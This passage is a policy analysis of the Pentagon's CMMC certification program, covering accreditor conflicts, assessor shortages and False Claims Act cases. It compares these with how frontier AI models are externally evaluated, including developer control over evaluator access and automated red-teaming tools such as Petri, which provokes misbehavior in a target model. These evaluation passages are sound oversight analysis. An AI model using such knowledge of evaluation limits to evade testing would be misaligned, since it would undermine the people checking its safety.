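Without the three-year ban on assessing former consulting clients, assessors could grade their own advice or hint that buying advice would make the assessment easier. eCFR's *§ 170.8 Accreditation Body* also requires the Cyber AB's staff and directors to report conflicts to the program office in writing. They must stay out of CMMC work for a year after leaving the Cyber AB, a restriction that doesn't apply to assessors who leave a C3PAO.

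Certifying individual assessors created another conflict, because the Cyber AB would be approving firms based partly on credentials it had issued itself. The 2020 contract called for a separate and independent organization to do the certifying, but for five years a wholly owned subsidiary of the Cyber AB did it. In December 2025 the Cyber AB handed the role to ISACA, a professional association known for certifying IT auditors, according to ISACA's announcement, *Association takes on leading role in worldwide cybersecurity certification initiative*. The move was complete by April 2026. ISACA will still earn more if more people take its courses and exams, but it has other business and a reputation older than CMMC.

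The machine shop still hires and pays its own assessor. A small C3PAO may not be able to afford to lose a large client, even though the Cyber AB can afford to lose a C3PAO. Supervision is the main defense against the resulting pressure to please clients, and the 2025 audit is the best available evidence of how good that supervision was.

The department could have weakened the C3PAOs' incentive to please clients by assigning assessors to contractors, or by collecting the fees and paying the C3PAOs itself. Either would have made the department responsible for delays and prices, a responsibility it had created a private market to avoid. Contractors would also have lost the chance to shop for a lower price, and cost was already their chief complaint.

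### What AI evaluators depend on

Some of the best-known AI evaluators depend less on payment from the companies they assess than C3PAOs do. METR has said that it does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations. It is funded mainly by donations, although it accepts free access to models and computation, as it did from OpenAI when it investigated the Hugging Face hack. The government institutes in Britain and the United States are publicly funded. Commercial evaluators such as Irregular sell their services to developers, so they are in much the same position as C3PAOs.

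The FrontierMath test shows how a payment can damage trust without changing a result. OpenAI paid for the test's creation and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI, which built the test, had agreed not to disclose OpenAI's role until about the time OpenAI announced o3's score in December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know who was paying. Epoch AI held back some problems for its own checks and said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the rest. It also admitted that it should have been more open. CMMC's rules would have required someone to disclose an arrangement like this at the start.

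AI evaluators depend on developers for access much more than C3PAOs depend on contractors. A contractor that refuses to show a C3PAO its systems gets no certificate and, under the program's original design, no contract. An AI developer can choose which version of a model an evaluator sees, for how long and with which safeguards in place, and can decline to invite the evaluator back. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days, compared with months for earlier models. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient. Researchers who test a model without an invitation can have their accounts suspended for breaking the terms of service. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to punish good-faith safety research.

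A company that controls an assessor's access can also gain control over what the assessor publishes. When METR published its report on GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because METR had seen sensitive information. METR said this was not true of the other reports on its website. Approval may have been a reasonable condition for deeper access, and METR deserves credit for disclosing it, but readers can't tell what the report would have said without it. Neither C3PAOs nor the future Illinois auditors need the company's approval for what they write, although Illinois developers can redact the copies that others see.

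People also move between AI developers and the organizations that assess them, though nobody seems to publish figures on how often. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of its American counterpart, joined Anthropic in 2025. Few people know how to test frontier models, and most of them learned by working for a developer, so these moves are not evidence of bias.

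A long ban on such moves would leave evaluators short of competent staff. It would be more practical to bar evaluators from assessing a company that employed them in the past few years, and to require them to sell any shares they hold in a developer. Shares matter more in AI than in defense contracting because an early employee's stake could be worth far more than any audit fee.

### Accreditor, license or common fund

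Governments could try to secure independent AI assessment in several ways, and the proposals address different weaknesses.

An accreditor would approve evaluators and remove bad ones, as the Cyber AB does. California is taking a similar approach with its registry of auditors and its framework for verification organizations. Firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001 already have a similar system, with their own international standard. Accreditation is good at excluding unqualified evaluators, provided that the accreditor properly checks their qualifications. It doesn't stop developers from choosing and paying their evaluators, and it doesn't give evaluators access to developers.

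An accreditor's independence also depends on the size of its market. The Cyber AB doesn't rely much on any one C3PAO's fees because it has thousands of payers. If a dozen AI evaluators had to support an accreditor with a $5 million budget, each would supply about 8 percent of its income, and expelling one would hurt its finances. An accreditor for AI would probably need public money.

Under a licensing system, the government would approve evaluators directly and could withdraw its approval. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a version of this called regulatory markets. Private regulators would compete for developers' business, while the government set the outcomes they had to achieve and revoked the licenses of those that fell short. This puts responsibility on an authority with legal powers, which the Cyber AB lacks. But competing for developers' business would again give regulators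 an incentive to be lenient, so the government would have to recheck some of their work. The Defense Department had a team, DIBCAC, that could do this kind of checking, but the department's program office still did not review the accreditor's records.

Under a pooled fund, developers would pay a levy, and a public body or trustee would choose and pay the evaluators. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors who were assigned at random, paid from a central pool and subject to spot checks reported more truthfully than those hired by the factories. Because the arrangement included spot checks, the experiment doesn't show that changing who pays is enough.

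A levy of 0.1 percent of revenue would cost frontier developers little. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws would pay $500,000 a year, not much more than the $400,000 of computation in METR's Hugging Face investigation. A levy would have been much harder to apply to defense contractors, because the department would have had to collect it from tens of thousands of small companies and schedule their assessments.

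A fund with a legal right of access looks like the best fit for AI, because the developers are few and rich and the evaluators' main weakness is that they need the developers' permission. The fund would still need to test evaluators' competence, but a public body choosing among a dozen evaluators could examine each one closely without a separate accreditor. That body would have its own conflicts of interest, because a government that buys AI for its military and wants its own country's developers to lead may not want to hire the evaluator most likely to delay a release. Such favoritism would be easier to see if the body published its reasons for each appointment and evaluators could publish their findings without approval from the government or the developer.

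## Training enough assessors before the deadline

In August 2026 the CMMC program had a little over 1,100 certified assessors, and the Defense Department expected about 76,600 contractors to need an outside assessment at some point. The department had planned to spread the first assessments over seven years, so the serious shortage would not have begun until late 2027.

### How the supply grew

The Inspector General counted 48 authorized C3PAOs in September 2023. GAO got its December 2025 figures from department officials, and the August 2026 figures come from the Cyber AB. The figures for the months between, and most of the certificate totals, come from *CMMC Ecosystem by the Numbers* (2026), in which Secureframe, a compliance software vendor, compiles what the Cyber AB announces at its monthly town halls.

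| Date | Authorized C3PAOs | Certified assessors | Level 2 certificates so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 48 | – | – |
| October 2025 | 83 | 567 | 431 |
| December 2025 | 92 | 633 | 559 |
| March 2026 | 103 | 759 | 1,074 |
| August 2026 | Over 110 | Over 1,100 | About 2,000 |

Between December and August, the number of C3PAOs grew by about a fifth and the number of assessors by about three-quarters, so the average firm went from seven assessors to ten. The number of firms is therefore a poor measure of capacity, although people often quote it. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported experts' view that the Pentagon needs thousands of assessors instead of about 100, but the 100 is the number of firms. The 103 C3PAOs that spring already had more than 750 assessors.

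Each team also needs a lead assessor, but the supply of leads did not limit the number of teams. In December, 290 of the 633 assessors were qualified as leads, more than enough for every team of three to have one.

### How many certificates, and by when

In the cost analysis for its final rule, the Department of Defense (2024) expected 517 companies to get their first Level 2 certificate in the first year, 2,599 in the second and 8,666 in the third. It expected about 16,600 in each of the next three years and 14,994 in the seventh, for a total of 76,598. If the first year began with Phase 1 in November 2025, the department expected only 517 companies to have certificates by November 10, 2026, when Phase 2 was due to start.

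Public discussion often paired that date with the total number of companies that need certificates, which is not the number that needed one in 2026. Ancitus (2026), a vendor, called November 10 the most important date on a chief executive's calendar, then noted that more than 76,000 contractors needed certificates and fewer than 1,100 had them. Both figures are roughly right, but a reader would conclude that some 75,000 companies were about to miss a deadline. Payam Pourkhomami, whose firm OSIbeyond is not a C3PAO, told Host that about 1 percent of the 100,000 companies that need Level 2 certification had it. David McKeown had once put the total at about 80,000 companies and thought that probably all of them would need an assessment, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Expects More Companies to Need CMMC Level 2 Assessments*.

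The department caused some of the confusion itself. Early in the rule, it estimated 135 assessments in the first year, 673 in the second, 2,252 in the third and 4,452 in the fourth. These numbers match the forecast for companies that are not small, if the fourth year includes renewals for the 135 companies assessed in the first. Anyone who took them for the whole program would underestimate demand by almost three-quarters. The accompanying text gives 8,350 as the number of medium and large companies that need certificates, while the forecast has 19,909 companies that are not small. The department did not explain the difference.

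A more basic weakness of the forecast is that it is partly a guess about supply. The department put the peak in the fourth year because it expected the supply of assessors to have grown enough by then, so using the forecast to show that supply would meet demand is circular.

Real demand in the first year of Phase 2 could easily have exceeded 2,599. From 2019 to 2021, an average of 31,338 companies a year won contracts or orders containing the main clause on protecting CUI, and the department counted a third of them, 10,446, as affected in any one year. Some of those companies hold no CUI, because the clause goes into nearly every defense contract, but the count also leaves out subcontractors, which would have needed certificates too if they handled CUI.

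### What 1,100 assessors can do

A C3PAO must assign at least three certified assessors to each assessment, so 1,100 assessors can form about 366 teams. The number of assessments a team can finish in a year is much less certain. In its Federal Register cost analysis for the 2024 rule, the department budgeted 120 hours of C3PAO time for a small company, divided among three people, and 200 hours for a larger one, divided among five, which is 40 hours per assessor in both cases. Secureframe estimates that an assessment takes two to six weeks of active work, which seems closer to practice, since assessors have to wait for documents and interviews.

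The table assumes that each team completes one assessment a month, or about 4,400 a year across all 366 teams. It also includes renewals, which would start in the fourth year because a certificate lasts three years.

| Year beginning in November | First certificates forecast | Renewals | Total assessments | Shortfall with 1,100 assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 517 | 0 | 517 | None |
| 2026 | 2,599 | 0 | 2,599 | None |
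| 2027 | 8,666 | 0 | 8,666 | 4,300 |
| 2028 | 16,610 | 517 | 17,127 | 12,700 |
| 2029 | 16,606 | 2,599 | 19,205 | 14,800 |
| 2030 | 16,606 | 8,666 | 25,272 | 20,900 |
| 2031 | 14,994 | 17,127 | 32,121 | 27,700 |

After that, renewals alone would average about 25,500 a year. If each team completed one assessment a month, the program would permanently need nearly 6,400 assessors, almost six times as many as it had in August 2026.

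The third assessor on each team, the quality reviewer, does less work than the other two and could serve several teams, so the estimate of 4,400 assessments a year may be too low. But many certified assessors spend their time advising contractors instead of assessing them. Secureframe guesses that only 40 percent are active. If so, the program could do about 1,760 assessments a year, roughly 840 fewer than the forecast need for the first year of Phase 2.

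Kirsten Davies cited a lack of assessors when the department suspended Phase 2. Under the department's forecast, there were enough assessors for November 2026 if most of them were working, and slightly too few if most were not. If 10,446 companies had needed an assessment that year, there would have been far too few either way. If all the remaining companies had needed certificates by November, the assessors would have taken 17 years to assess them.

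### What 2,000 certificates mean

C3PAOs had issued roughly 2,000 certificates by August 2026, less than 3 percent of the eventual total. But about 1,500 of those came after Phase 1 began, three times what the department had forecast for that whole first year.

Secureframe argues that contractors, not assessors, were holding the program back, because new certificates fell in two months when the number of assessors rose. In November 2025 the number of assessors rose by 10 percent, while new certificates fell from 65 to 28. In February the number of assessors rose by 9 percent, while new certificates fell from 214 to 123.

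Monthly numbers are a weak test of this, because a new assessor's first certificate comes weeks or months after the assessor qualifies. Secureframe's main calculation also contains a mistake. Secureframe assumes that 40 percent of the 759 assessors in March were active and that each took part in 1.5 assessments that month, which gives 455 "slots". It then divides the 178 new certificates by the 455 slots and concludes that 39 percent of capacity was used. But the slots are places on teams, and with three assessors on a team, they are enough for only about 152 assessments, fewer than the 178 certificates that C3PAOs issued. On Secureframe's own assumptions, the active assessors had no spare capacity.

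Its most cautious estimate assumes that all 759 assessors work in teams of two or three, which would keep them 59 percent busy. Whether there are enough assessors therefore depends on how many are active, and Secureframe's figure of 40 percent is a guess. The number of certificates also understates the assessors' work, because assessing contractors that fail takes time.

The contractors' lack of readiness is better evidence of weak demand. The average score in CyberSheath's 2026 survey was 51, below the 88 that a company needs even for a conditional certificate, so the typical contractor would have wasted its money on an assessment. Contractors have had to meet the 110 requirements since the end of 2017, but they could put off individual items by listing them in a plan of action. The department admitted in the rule that some companies wrote plans with no end date and delayed full compliance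 for years. During Phase 1, a contractor usually needed a certificate only if the military office behind the contract had chosen to require one.

The pace of certification changed little as the deadline approached. From the end of March to mid-August, C3PAOs issued about 200 certificates a month, slightly fewer than in January, even though there were far more assessors than in January. The last month of that period came after the suspension, which may have lowered the average, but a rush before November should have been visible by June.

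Weak demand and limited supply also cause each other. A C3PAO hires assessors when it has customers waiting, and contractors have little reason to book an assessment if they expect the deadline to slip. By this account, the spare capacity in early 2026 did not show that the program would have had enough assessors in 2028.

### What slowed the supply

The department caused the longest delay. It announced the revised program in November 2021 but didn't issue the final rule until October 2024, a period the Cyber AB calls a "protracted three-year federal rulemaking pause". C3PAOs had to meet all 110 requirements and pass DIBCAC's assessment before they could earn anything, and during the pause no contract required the assessments they sold. About 80 percent of them are small businesses, and according to the Cyber AB, they can't pass these costs on to the government as a defense contractor can.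 The number of assessors grew quickly once contracts required certification, nearly doubling in the ten months after October 2025. This makes the pause the most likely main cause of the shortage, and the one that better training courses could not have fixed.

Each assessor needs a favorable result from a "Tier 3" background investigation, which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency takes several months to conduct. Certified professionals, the junior members of assessment teams, need one as well. The Cyber AB wants the department to accept commercial background checks instead. It points out that contractors' own staff handle CUI every day without such an investigation, while assessors will seldom see any. The Cyber AB's objection to the delay is reasonable, but it understates the risk. An assessor learns the unfixed weaknesses of one defense company after another, which a foreign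 intelligence service might value more than any single company's drawings. Letting assessors start under supervision while the investigation continues would be a safer way to save time.

The three-assessor minimum is the easiest limit to change. The Cyber AB proposes two, a lead assessor who does the work and a second who reviews it. The 1,100 assessors would then make 550 teams and could complete about 6,600 assessments a year, 50% more than before, without training anyone new. A lead assessor could probably assess a small company alone if it has a few computers and an experienced IT provider. But no other assessor would be present, and the reviewer would see only the evidence that the lead assessor chose to record, so a lenient assessor would be harder to catch.

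DIBCAC must assess every C3PAO, which limits the number of firms more than the number of assessors, since a new assessor can join an existing firm. According to GAO, 14 firms were waiting for DIBCAC in December 2025, and another 14 had passed but were waiting for the Cyber AB's authorization. DIBCAC is a small team with other work. It had assessed 357 organizations by October 2024, or about 70 a year since its creation. Under the department's forecast, it would have had to do 169 Level 3 assessments in the program's third year and 323 in the fourth, in addition to assessing new C3PAOs.

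A new edition of the standard would take up still more of the assessors' time. Cyber AB officials and the organization that certifies assessors told GAO that they might need up to a year to update the training and exams after the department settled the rules for a new edition.

The department could also have reduced the number of assessments. If small companies worked inside a secure computer environment run by the government or a large contractor, an assessor could check that environment once for all of them, then check only the remaining requirements at each company. The Cyber AB suggests this as one of the few ways to cut costs substantially. Commenters on the 2024 rule asked for something similar, but the department declined to make it a substitute for assessment. The department has since tried the idea on a small scale in a pilot called Valion Cloud, which had 75 participants in July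 2025, and the Army was planning a marketplace of such environments.

### Waivers as the only fallback

GAO reported in March 2026 that the department had six of the seven elements of a complete strategy. The department had only partly addressed the seventh, identifying outside factors that could keep the program from reaching its goals. It relied on private firms to build enough capacity and had not written down what it would do if they didn't.

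Officials explained to GAO that they considered these factors outside the department's control and had not known they needed to document them. GAO answered that planning for things outside one's control is a main purpose of risk management. Under the department's own risk management guide, programs should have contingency plans for this kind of problem.

The officials' fallback was to waive the requirement, which a January 2025 memo allowed senior acquisition officials to do for particular contracts. But the memo ruled out waivers for work that only cleared defense contractors, those permitted to handle classified information, can do. Their subcontractors would still have needed certificates, however long the wait for an assessor. Waivers were therefore unavailable for some of the most sensitive work, where a delay could also do the most harm.

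The department phased in the requirement partly to give assessors time to train, and it extended Phase 1 by six months after public comments. But it had not decided what to do if the phases turned out to be too fast. It could, for example, have promised to start Phase 2 with the most sensitive contracts and add others only when the average wait for an assessment was below a set number of weeks. Contractors and C3PAOs would then have known in advance how a shortage would affect the schedule. The department agreed with GAO's recommendation to document these factors and plan for them, and four months later it suspended Phase 2.

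The Cyber AB replied to the department in August that capacity had been growing at a steady rate and would have been sufficient by the end of 2028. It gave no calculation, but a rough one is possible from the published numbers. The program is forecast to need about 4,300 assessors in the year beginning in November 2028. It gained some 470 between December 2025 and August 2026. If it kept adding the same number each month, it would have about 2,800 assessors by the end of 2028. If it kept growing by the same percentage, about 7 percent a month, it would have nearly 8,000.

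So the Cyber AB could have been right, but only if growth had compounded for more than two years. The growth so far happened while firms expected Phase 2 to create customers. The Cyber AB also has a reason to be optimistic, because it wants the department to stay committed to the program.

### How many people can assess frontier AI

AI assessment has the opposite problem. There are few companies to assess, but also very few people who can do it.

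Britain's AI Security Institute has the largest team of AI evaluators, with more than 100 technical staff in 2025. METR and Apollo Research each had a few dozen employees at most. Including CAISI, commercial evaluators such as Irregular, and university groups, the total was probably a few hundred people, many of whom mainly do research. This is a rough estimate because AI evaluators have no register like the Cyber AB's marketplace.

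Several of these groups often test the same model. METR, Apollo Research, Irregular (then called Pattern Labs) and SecureBio, which studies biological risks, all assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 around its release in August 2025. Apollo Research and the British and American institutes tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A reasonable estimate is three outside assessments for each major release.

| Work | Assumptions | Full-time staff needed |
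|---|---|---|
| Testing models | 30 major releases a year, three assessments each, five people for four weeks | 40 |
| Auditing companies | Five developers a year, ten people for six months each | 29 |

All the assumptions in the table are guesses, except the three assessments per release. They imply that about 70 people could do the work. A second estimate is based on the British institute's record. It tested more than 30 models in roughly its first two years, or about 15 a year, with roughly seven technical staff for each model tested in a year. At that rate, thirty releases would need about 200 people. This estimate is higher because it includes the time spent inventing tests, which is also necessary.

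A few hundred people can cover a need of between 70 and 200 only if enough of them are available, and several things reduce their availability. Frontier developers want to hire them. The British institute advertised technical posts in 2025 at up to £145,000 (about $190,000), while developers offered researchers salaries above $300,000, often with shares as well. A C3PAO may also lose an assessor to a defense contractor, but it can look for a replacement in the large general market for cybersecurity staff. Far fewer people could replace an evaluator who knows how to draw out a model's hidden abilities, and some of them already work for the company under assessment.

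A C3PAO can spread its work over the year, but AI evaluators have to work when a developer is about to release a model. If 30 releases fell at random through the year and each took four weeks to test, evaluators would be working on two or three models at a time on average, but for about one week in twelve they would have five or more. Developers also tend to release models soon after their rivals do, so the real peaks would be higher. When evaluators are overloaded, a developer in a hurry will give them less time.

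Illinois needs auditors by January 2028, and its supply is even smaller because a government institute is unlikely to do that work. An accounting firm could qualify by contracting with outside experts, but several seemingly competing firms might then rely on the same few experts. The state could check by asking each auditor which specialists it would use and how many weeks they have free.

GAO's criticism of the Pentagon's waivers also applies to the EU code's exception for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. The exception lets releases go ahead but doesn't increase the number of evaluators, and frequent use would make the evaluation commitment meaningless. Publishing each use would at least show regulators how serious the shortage is.

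### If the rules reached companies that use AI

The need for assessors would be far greater if governments also required assessments of companies that deploy AI, such as banks that use it to judge loan applications or employers that use it to sort candidates. In late 2025, about one in ten American companies with employees told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, which implies about 600,000 companies out of around six million. If a law required an annual audit of only one in twenty of them, and each audit occupied three people for a month, the country would need about 7,500 auditors. That is nearly seven times the number of certified CMMC assessors and dozens of times the number needed for frontier developers.

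These auditors would need different skills. Someone checking a lender's AI system has to understand lending rules, statistics and ordinary auditing, but does not need to judge whether a model could help build a weapon. Universities and accounting firms already train people in most of these subjects. As in the Pentagon's shortage, qualified people would exist but would need a course, an exam and a reason to expect work. Regulators would have to announce the requirement early and keep to the date, because private firms will not train thousands of auditors for a rule that may never apply.

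Many deployers buy the same software, so an assessor could examine the product once, and each customer would then need only a shorter check on how it uses the product. A secure environment that many contractors share saves work in the same way. The saving is limited because a hiring tool that treats one employer's applicants fairly may not do so at a company with different jobs and applicants.

### What AI tools could take over

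The Cyber AB recommends exploring AI to make CMMC assessments faster, but says the current CMMC regulation mostly forces assessors to work by hand. A new edition of the international standard for inspection bodies, ISO/IEC 17020:2026, sets limits on the use of AI and remote tools. Under the standard, a tool cannot be the sole authority for deciding whether a company conforms or for issuing a certificate, and a competent person must remain responsible.

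Within those limits, a tool could match a company's documents to the 320 assessment objectives, point out contradictions between the security plan and the network's actual settings, and check every account instead of a sample. It could not easily judge whether an administrator understands the procedure or whether visitors have escorts. If tools halved the time each assessment takes, 1,100 assessors could do about 8,800 a year. That would just cover the forecast for the year beginning in November 2027, but only about half of the next year's.

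AI evaluators can automate more of their work because the thing they test is itself software. No team could manually run the tens of thousands of trials needed to show that a safeguard almost never fails. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which one model plays a user who tries to provoke bad behavior from a second model, and a third model grades the results. A tool like this lets a few people test far more situations than they could by hand. Experts still have to decide which dangers to look for and check whether the grading model is right.

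Automated tools can replace scarce people with a resource that developers sell, which makes evaluators depend on those developers. If an evaluator uses a developer's model to test another model from the same developer, the two may share blind spots, and the evaluator could miss the same behavior that the developer missed. The tools are also expensive to run, as METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack showed. An evaluator therefore needs its own budget for computation and access to models from more than one company.

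## Punishing false compliance claims

Since July 2026, fear of punishment, mostly under the False Claims Act, has been the main thing keeping contractors honest when they report their own scores. Congress passed the Act in 1863 to stop suppliers from cheating the Union Army and strengthened it in 1986. Under the Act, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes the government three times its loss, plus a penalty for each claim.

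### From a false score to a lawsuit

Suppose the machine shop reports a perfect 110 while its staff log in with passwords alone and nobody has patched its server for a year. The shop makes a claim for money when it sends its next invoice, not when it files the score, because it is then billing under a contract whose security terms it has not met. The government reasoned this way about MORSE Corp's invoices, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

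The shop must also have acted "knowingly", which under the Act includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, as Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026) explains. The Act does not punish an administrator who tries to understand a requirement and honestly misreads it, but an affirming official who signs without asking anyone about the network risks liability.

Finally, the falsehood must be material, meaning that it could naturally influence the government's decision to pay. Contractors have their best defense on this point. In 2016 the Supreme Court held in *Escobar*, a health care case, that if the government keeps paying despite knowing about a violation, that is strong evidence the violation wasn't material. The Defense Department had known since at least 2019 that many contractors fell short, and it kept paying them. But that is different from knowing that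 a particular company fell short. CMMC also made materiality easier to prove, because its rules forbid awarding a contract to a company without the required status.

Courts have not settled whether false cybersecurity certifications are material. Mark A. Strauss Law's *Defense Contractor Pays $9M to Settle False Claims Act Whistleblower Lawsuit*, from a firm that represents whistleblowers, says the judge in the Aerojet Rocketdyne case found that the company's false certifications were material. But the judge was only deciding whether to dismiss the suit, a stage at which courts assume the allegations are true. Aerojet settled on the second day of trial, before a jury could decide.

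Anyone who learns of the machine shop's false score can sue on the government's behalf, in what lawyers call a qui tam suit. *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Willett, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion, describes the process. The whistleblower files in secret and notifies only the government, which has 60 days to investigate and can ask the court for more time. If the government declines to take over the case, the whistleblower can continue alone, although the government can still step in later and seek to end the suit. A successful whistleblower typically receives 15 to 30 percent of the recovery, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*.

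### What one contractor paid

In 2026, Honeywell Aerospace settled government allegations that two networks did not comply with NIST SP 800-171 from April 2020 through December 2023. The company admitted none of the allegations. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) gives enough detail to trace the money involved.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Restitution, the part that repays the government | $972,628 |
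| Three times that amount, which the Act allows | $2,917,884 |
| What Honeywell agreed to pay the government, 2.1 times the restitution | $2,042,519 |
| The whistleblower's share, 18.4 percent of the payment | $375,823 |
| What the government kept | $1,666,695 |
| Honeywell's separate payment for the whistleblower's legal costs | $350,000 |

If Honeywell had lost at trial, the court would have added a penalty of about $14,300 to $28,600 for each false claim, at 2025 rates. If Honeywell had sent one invoice a month for those 45 months, the penalties would have come to between $644,000 and $1.3 million, and the total to between $3.6 million and $4.2 million. On that assumption, the settlement cost Honeywell roughly half of what it would have owed after losing.

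The restitution figure of $972,628 is the hardest to justify, because failing to protect a drawing doesn't affect how well the part made from it fits the aircraft. A contractor can argue that the government lost nothing, while the government can argue that it paid for security it did not get. The agreement doesn't show how the two sides arrived at the figure.

### Who caught the false claims

Nine settlements since 2022 concern defense contractors or universities that allegedly fell short on cybersecurity.

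| Organization | Settled | Paid | When the alleged violations occurred | Who exposed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | July 2022 | $9 million | Before and around a 2015 lawsuit | Former employee |
| Penn State | October 2024 | $1.25 million | 2018 to 2023 | Former information chief of its research lab |
| MORSE Corp | March 2025 | $4.6 million | January 2018 to February 2023 | Head of security |
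| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | 2015 to 2021 | Former director of engineering |
| Aero Turbine and its owner | July 2025 | $1.75 million | – | The companies themselves |
| Georgia Tech's research corporation | September 2025 | $875,000 | Until December 2021 | Members of the university's cybersecurity team |
| Swiss Automation | December 2025 | $421,234 | – | Former quality control manager |
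| LOGZONE | June 2026 | $507,144 | May 2021 to March 2025 | DIBCAC |
| Honeywell Aerospace | September 2026 | $2.04 million | April 2020 to December 2023 | Former employee |

Insiders started seven of the nine cases, and most had jobs that let them compare the compliance paperwork with the actual network. The Justice Department's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M* reports that the former engineering director received $1.5 million, about 18 percent of the settlement. Brian Markus, who sued Aerojet and litigated the case himself, received $2.61 million, or 29 percent, according to the Justice Department's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Agrees to Pay $9 Million*. Whistleblowers who pursue a case without the government receive a larger share because they take on the work and the risk.

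Only LOGZONE's case came from a government assessment, done by DIBCAC in 2024. Foley's *DOJ's LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations* notes that no whistleblower took part. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* says the violations began in May 2021, so the company had billed the Navy for about three years before DIBCAC checked its compliance.

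The government did not have to prove a breach in any of these cases. Mayer Brown reports that Brenna Jenny, the Justice Department official in charge of this litigation, said in January 2026 that the cases are "not about data breaches" but about misrepresentation. Aerojet had reported attempts by state-sponsored hackers but allegedly left out that the targeted systems did not meet the minimum requirements, according to FCW's *Federal contractor to pay $9M to resolve cyber-related false claims case* (2022). Aero Turbine allegedly gave an Egyptian software company access to Air Force CUI, a more concrete harm than in most of the other cases. It paid less than MORSE Corp, whose settlement does not mention a breach, partly because Aero Turbine had turned itself in.

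A company that truthfully reports a low score can still face a suit over its promises to raise it. The government faulted Penn State, among other things, for failing to carry out its plans to fix known gaps, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments*.

Georgia Tech contested its case before settling, saying that nobody had stolen any data and that the government had told it the research did not need cybersecurity restrictions. If a court had accepted that account, the missing antivirus software would hardly have been material.

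MORSE Corp's case shows why it matters to whom an outside assessor reports. In January 2021 the company filed a score that was 246 points too high. A consultant working for the company told it so in July 2022, but it didn't correct the score in the department's database until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. A C3PAO would have uploaded the result. Health Net, which ran health benefits for service members, paid $11.2 million in 2025 after allegedly ignoring warnings from outside and internal auditors.

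The secrecy of whistleblower suits can also leave security gaps open. Honeywell's whistleblower sued in March 2022, but the alleged violations continued until the end of 2023. Secrecy gives the government time to investigate before the company can hide evidence, though attackers can exploit the gaps in the meantime.

The Justice Department recovered more than $52 million from nine cybersecurity settlements in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The amount had more than tripled in each of the previous two years, but it was less than 1 percent of the $6.8 billion the department recovered under the Act that year, most of it from health care. Five of the nine settlements involved NIST SP 800-171 and brought in about $17 million. Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, and Health Net together paid more than that.

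### Whether the threat deters anyone

The Cyber AB told the Defense Department in August 2026 that self-assessment does not work, even under the "presupposed deterrence" of the Act. Law firms instead emphasize the legal risk to contractors. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* suggests that the suspension "may arguably heighten" contractors' exposure, because self-assessment is now the main way to verify compliance. Law firms gain business when contractors worry about lawsuits.

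The Cyber AB's evidence is weaker than it sounds. The worst findings about contractors came from reviews that began in 2018 and 2019, but the Justice Department did not announce its campaign against false cybersecurity claims until October 2021, and the first known settlement, Aerojet's, came in July 2022. Few contractors could have feared this punishment when those reviews began. Reported scores have since risen and confidence in them has fallen, as one would expect if executives were growing more careful about what they sign. But the prospect of CMMC assessments would have had the same effect, so the surveys can't show which threat mattered more.

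A small company that considered only money might still choose to lie. The Small Business Administration estimated that a company that assesses itself would spend about $388,600 per certification, and LOGZONE paid $507,144 to settle. A company that saved the full $388,600 by doing nothing would come out ahead on average unless its chance of paying a settlement that size was above about 77 percent.

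The settlement is rarely the full cost, however. Legal fees, lost contracts and a damaged reputation could raise the total to, say, $5 million, and then an 8 percent chance of incurring it would be enough to deter a false claim. Honeywell's settlement left the government free to suspend the company from contracting, bring criminal charges or pursue individual employees. The risk to individuals should worry affirming officials, because their names are on the record.

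The actual risk is probably well below even 8 percent. The department expected roughly 76,600 companies to need a certificate. If one in ten of them were misreporting, five settlements a year would catch about 1 in 250 of the misreporting companies over six years, the usual time limit for a suit. The one in ten is a guess, and many suits are still secret. Sidley's *DAAG Brenna Jenny Warns Heightened FCA Enforcement Is “The New Normal”* reports that the Justice Department has issued more than 1,000 demands for evidence in each of the past four years, covering all kinds of fraud. But ten times as many settlements would still catch only about 4 percent of the misreporting companies.

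Each false score still creates liability, as the law firms say, but the suspension probably lowered the chance of getting caught, because fewer outsiders now look at contractors' networks. With C3PAO assessments in place, many companies with inflated scores would have failed before they won a contract, and the Justice Department would have had less to punish. Random DIBCAC visits would partly make up for the lost assessments. Their results should be published, because a company can't estimate its risk from a few press releases.

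### The constitutional challenge to whistleblower suits

Because insiders start most of these cases, enforcement also depends on whether private people may sue on the government's behalf. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida, Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, ruled in *Zafirov* that they may not. She reasoned that whistleblowers who bring these suits wield significant federal power without being appointed as the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires. The case concerned Medicare billing, but the ruling would have applied equally to a defense contractor.

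The Eleventh Circuit, the region's appeals court, vacated that decision on September 1, 2026. The panel unanimously held that whistleblowers are not officers, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026). It sent the case back for the lower court to consider two other arguments, that these suits take executive power from the president and that they prevent the president from ensuring the laws are faithfully executed.

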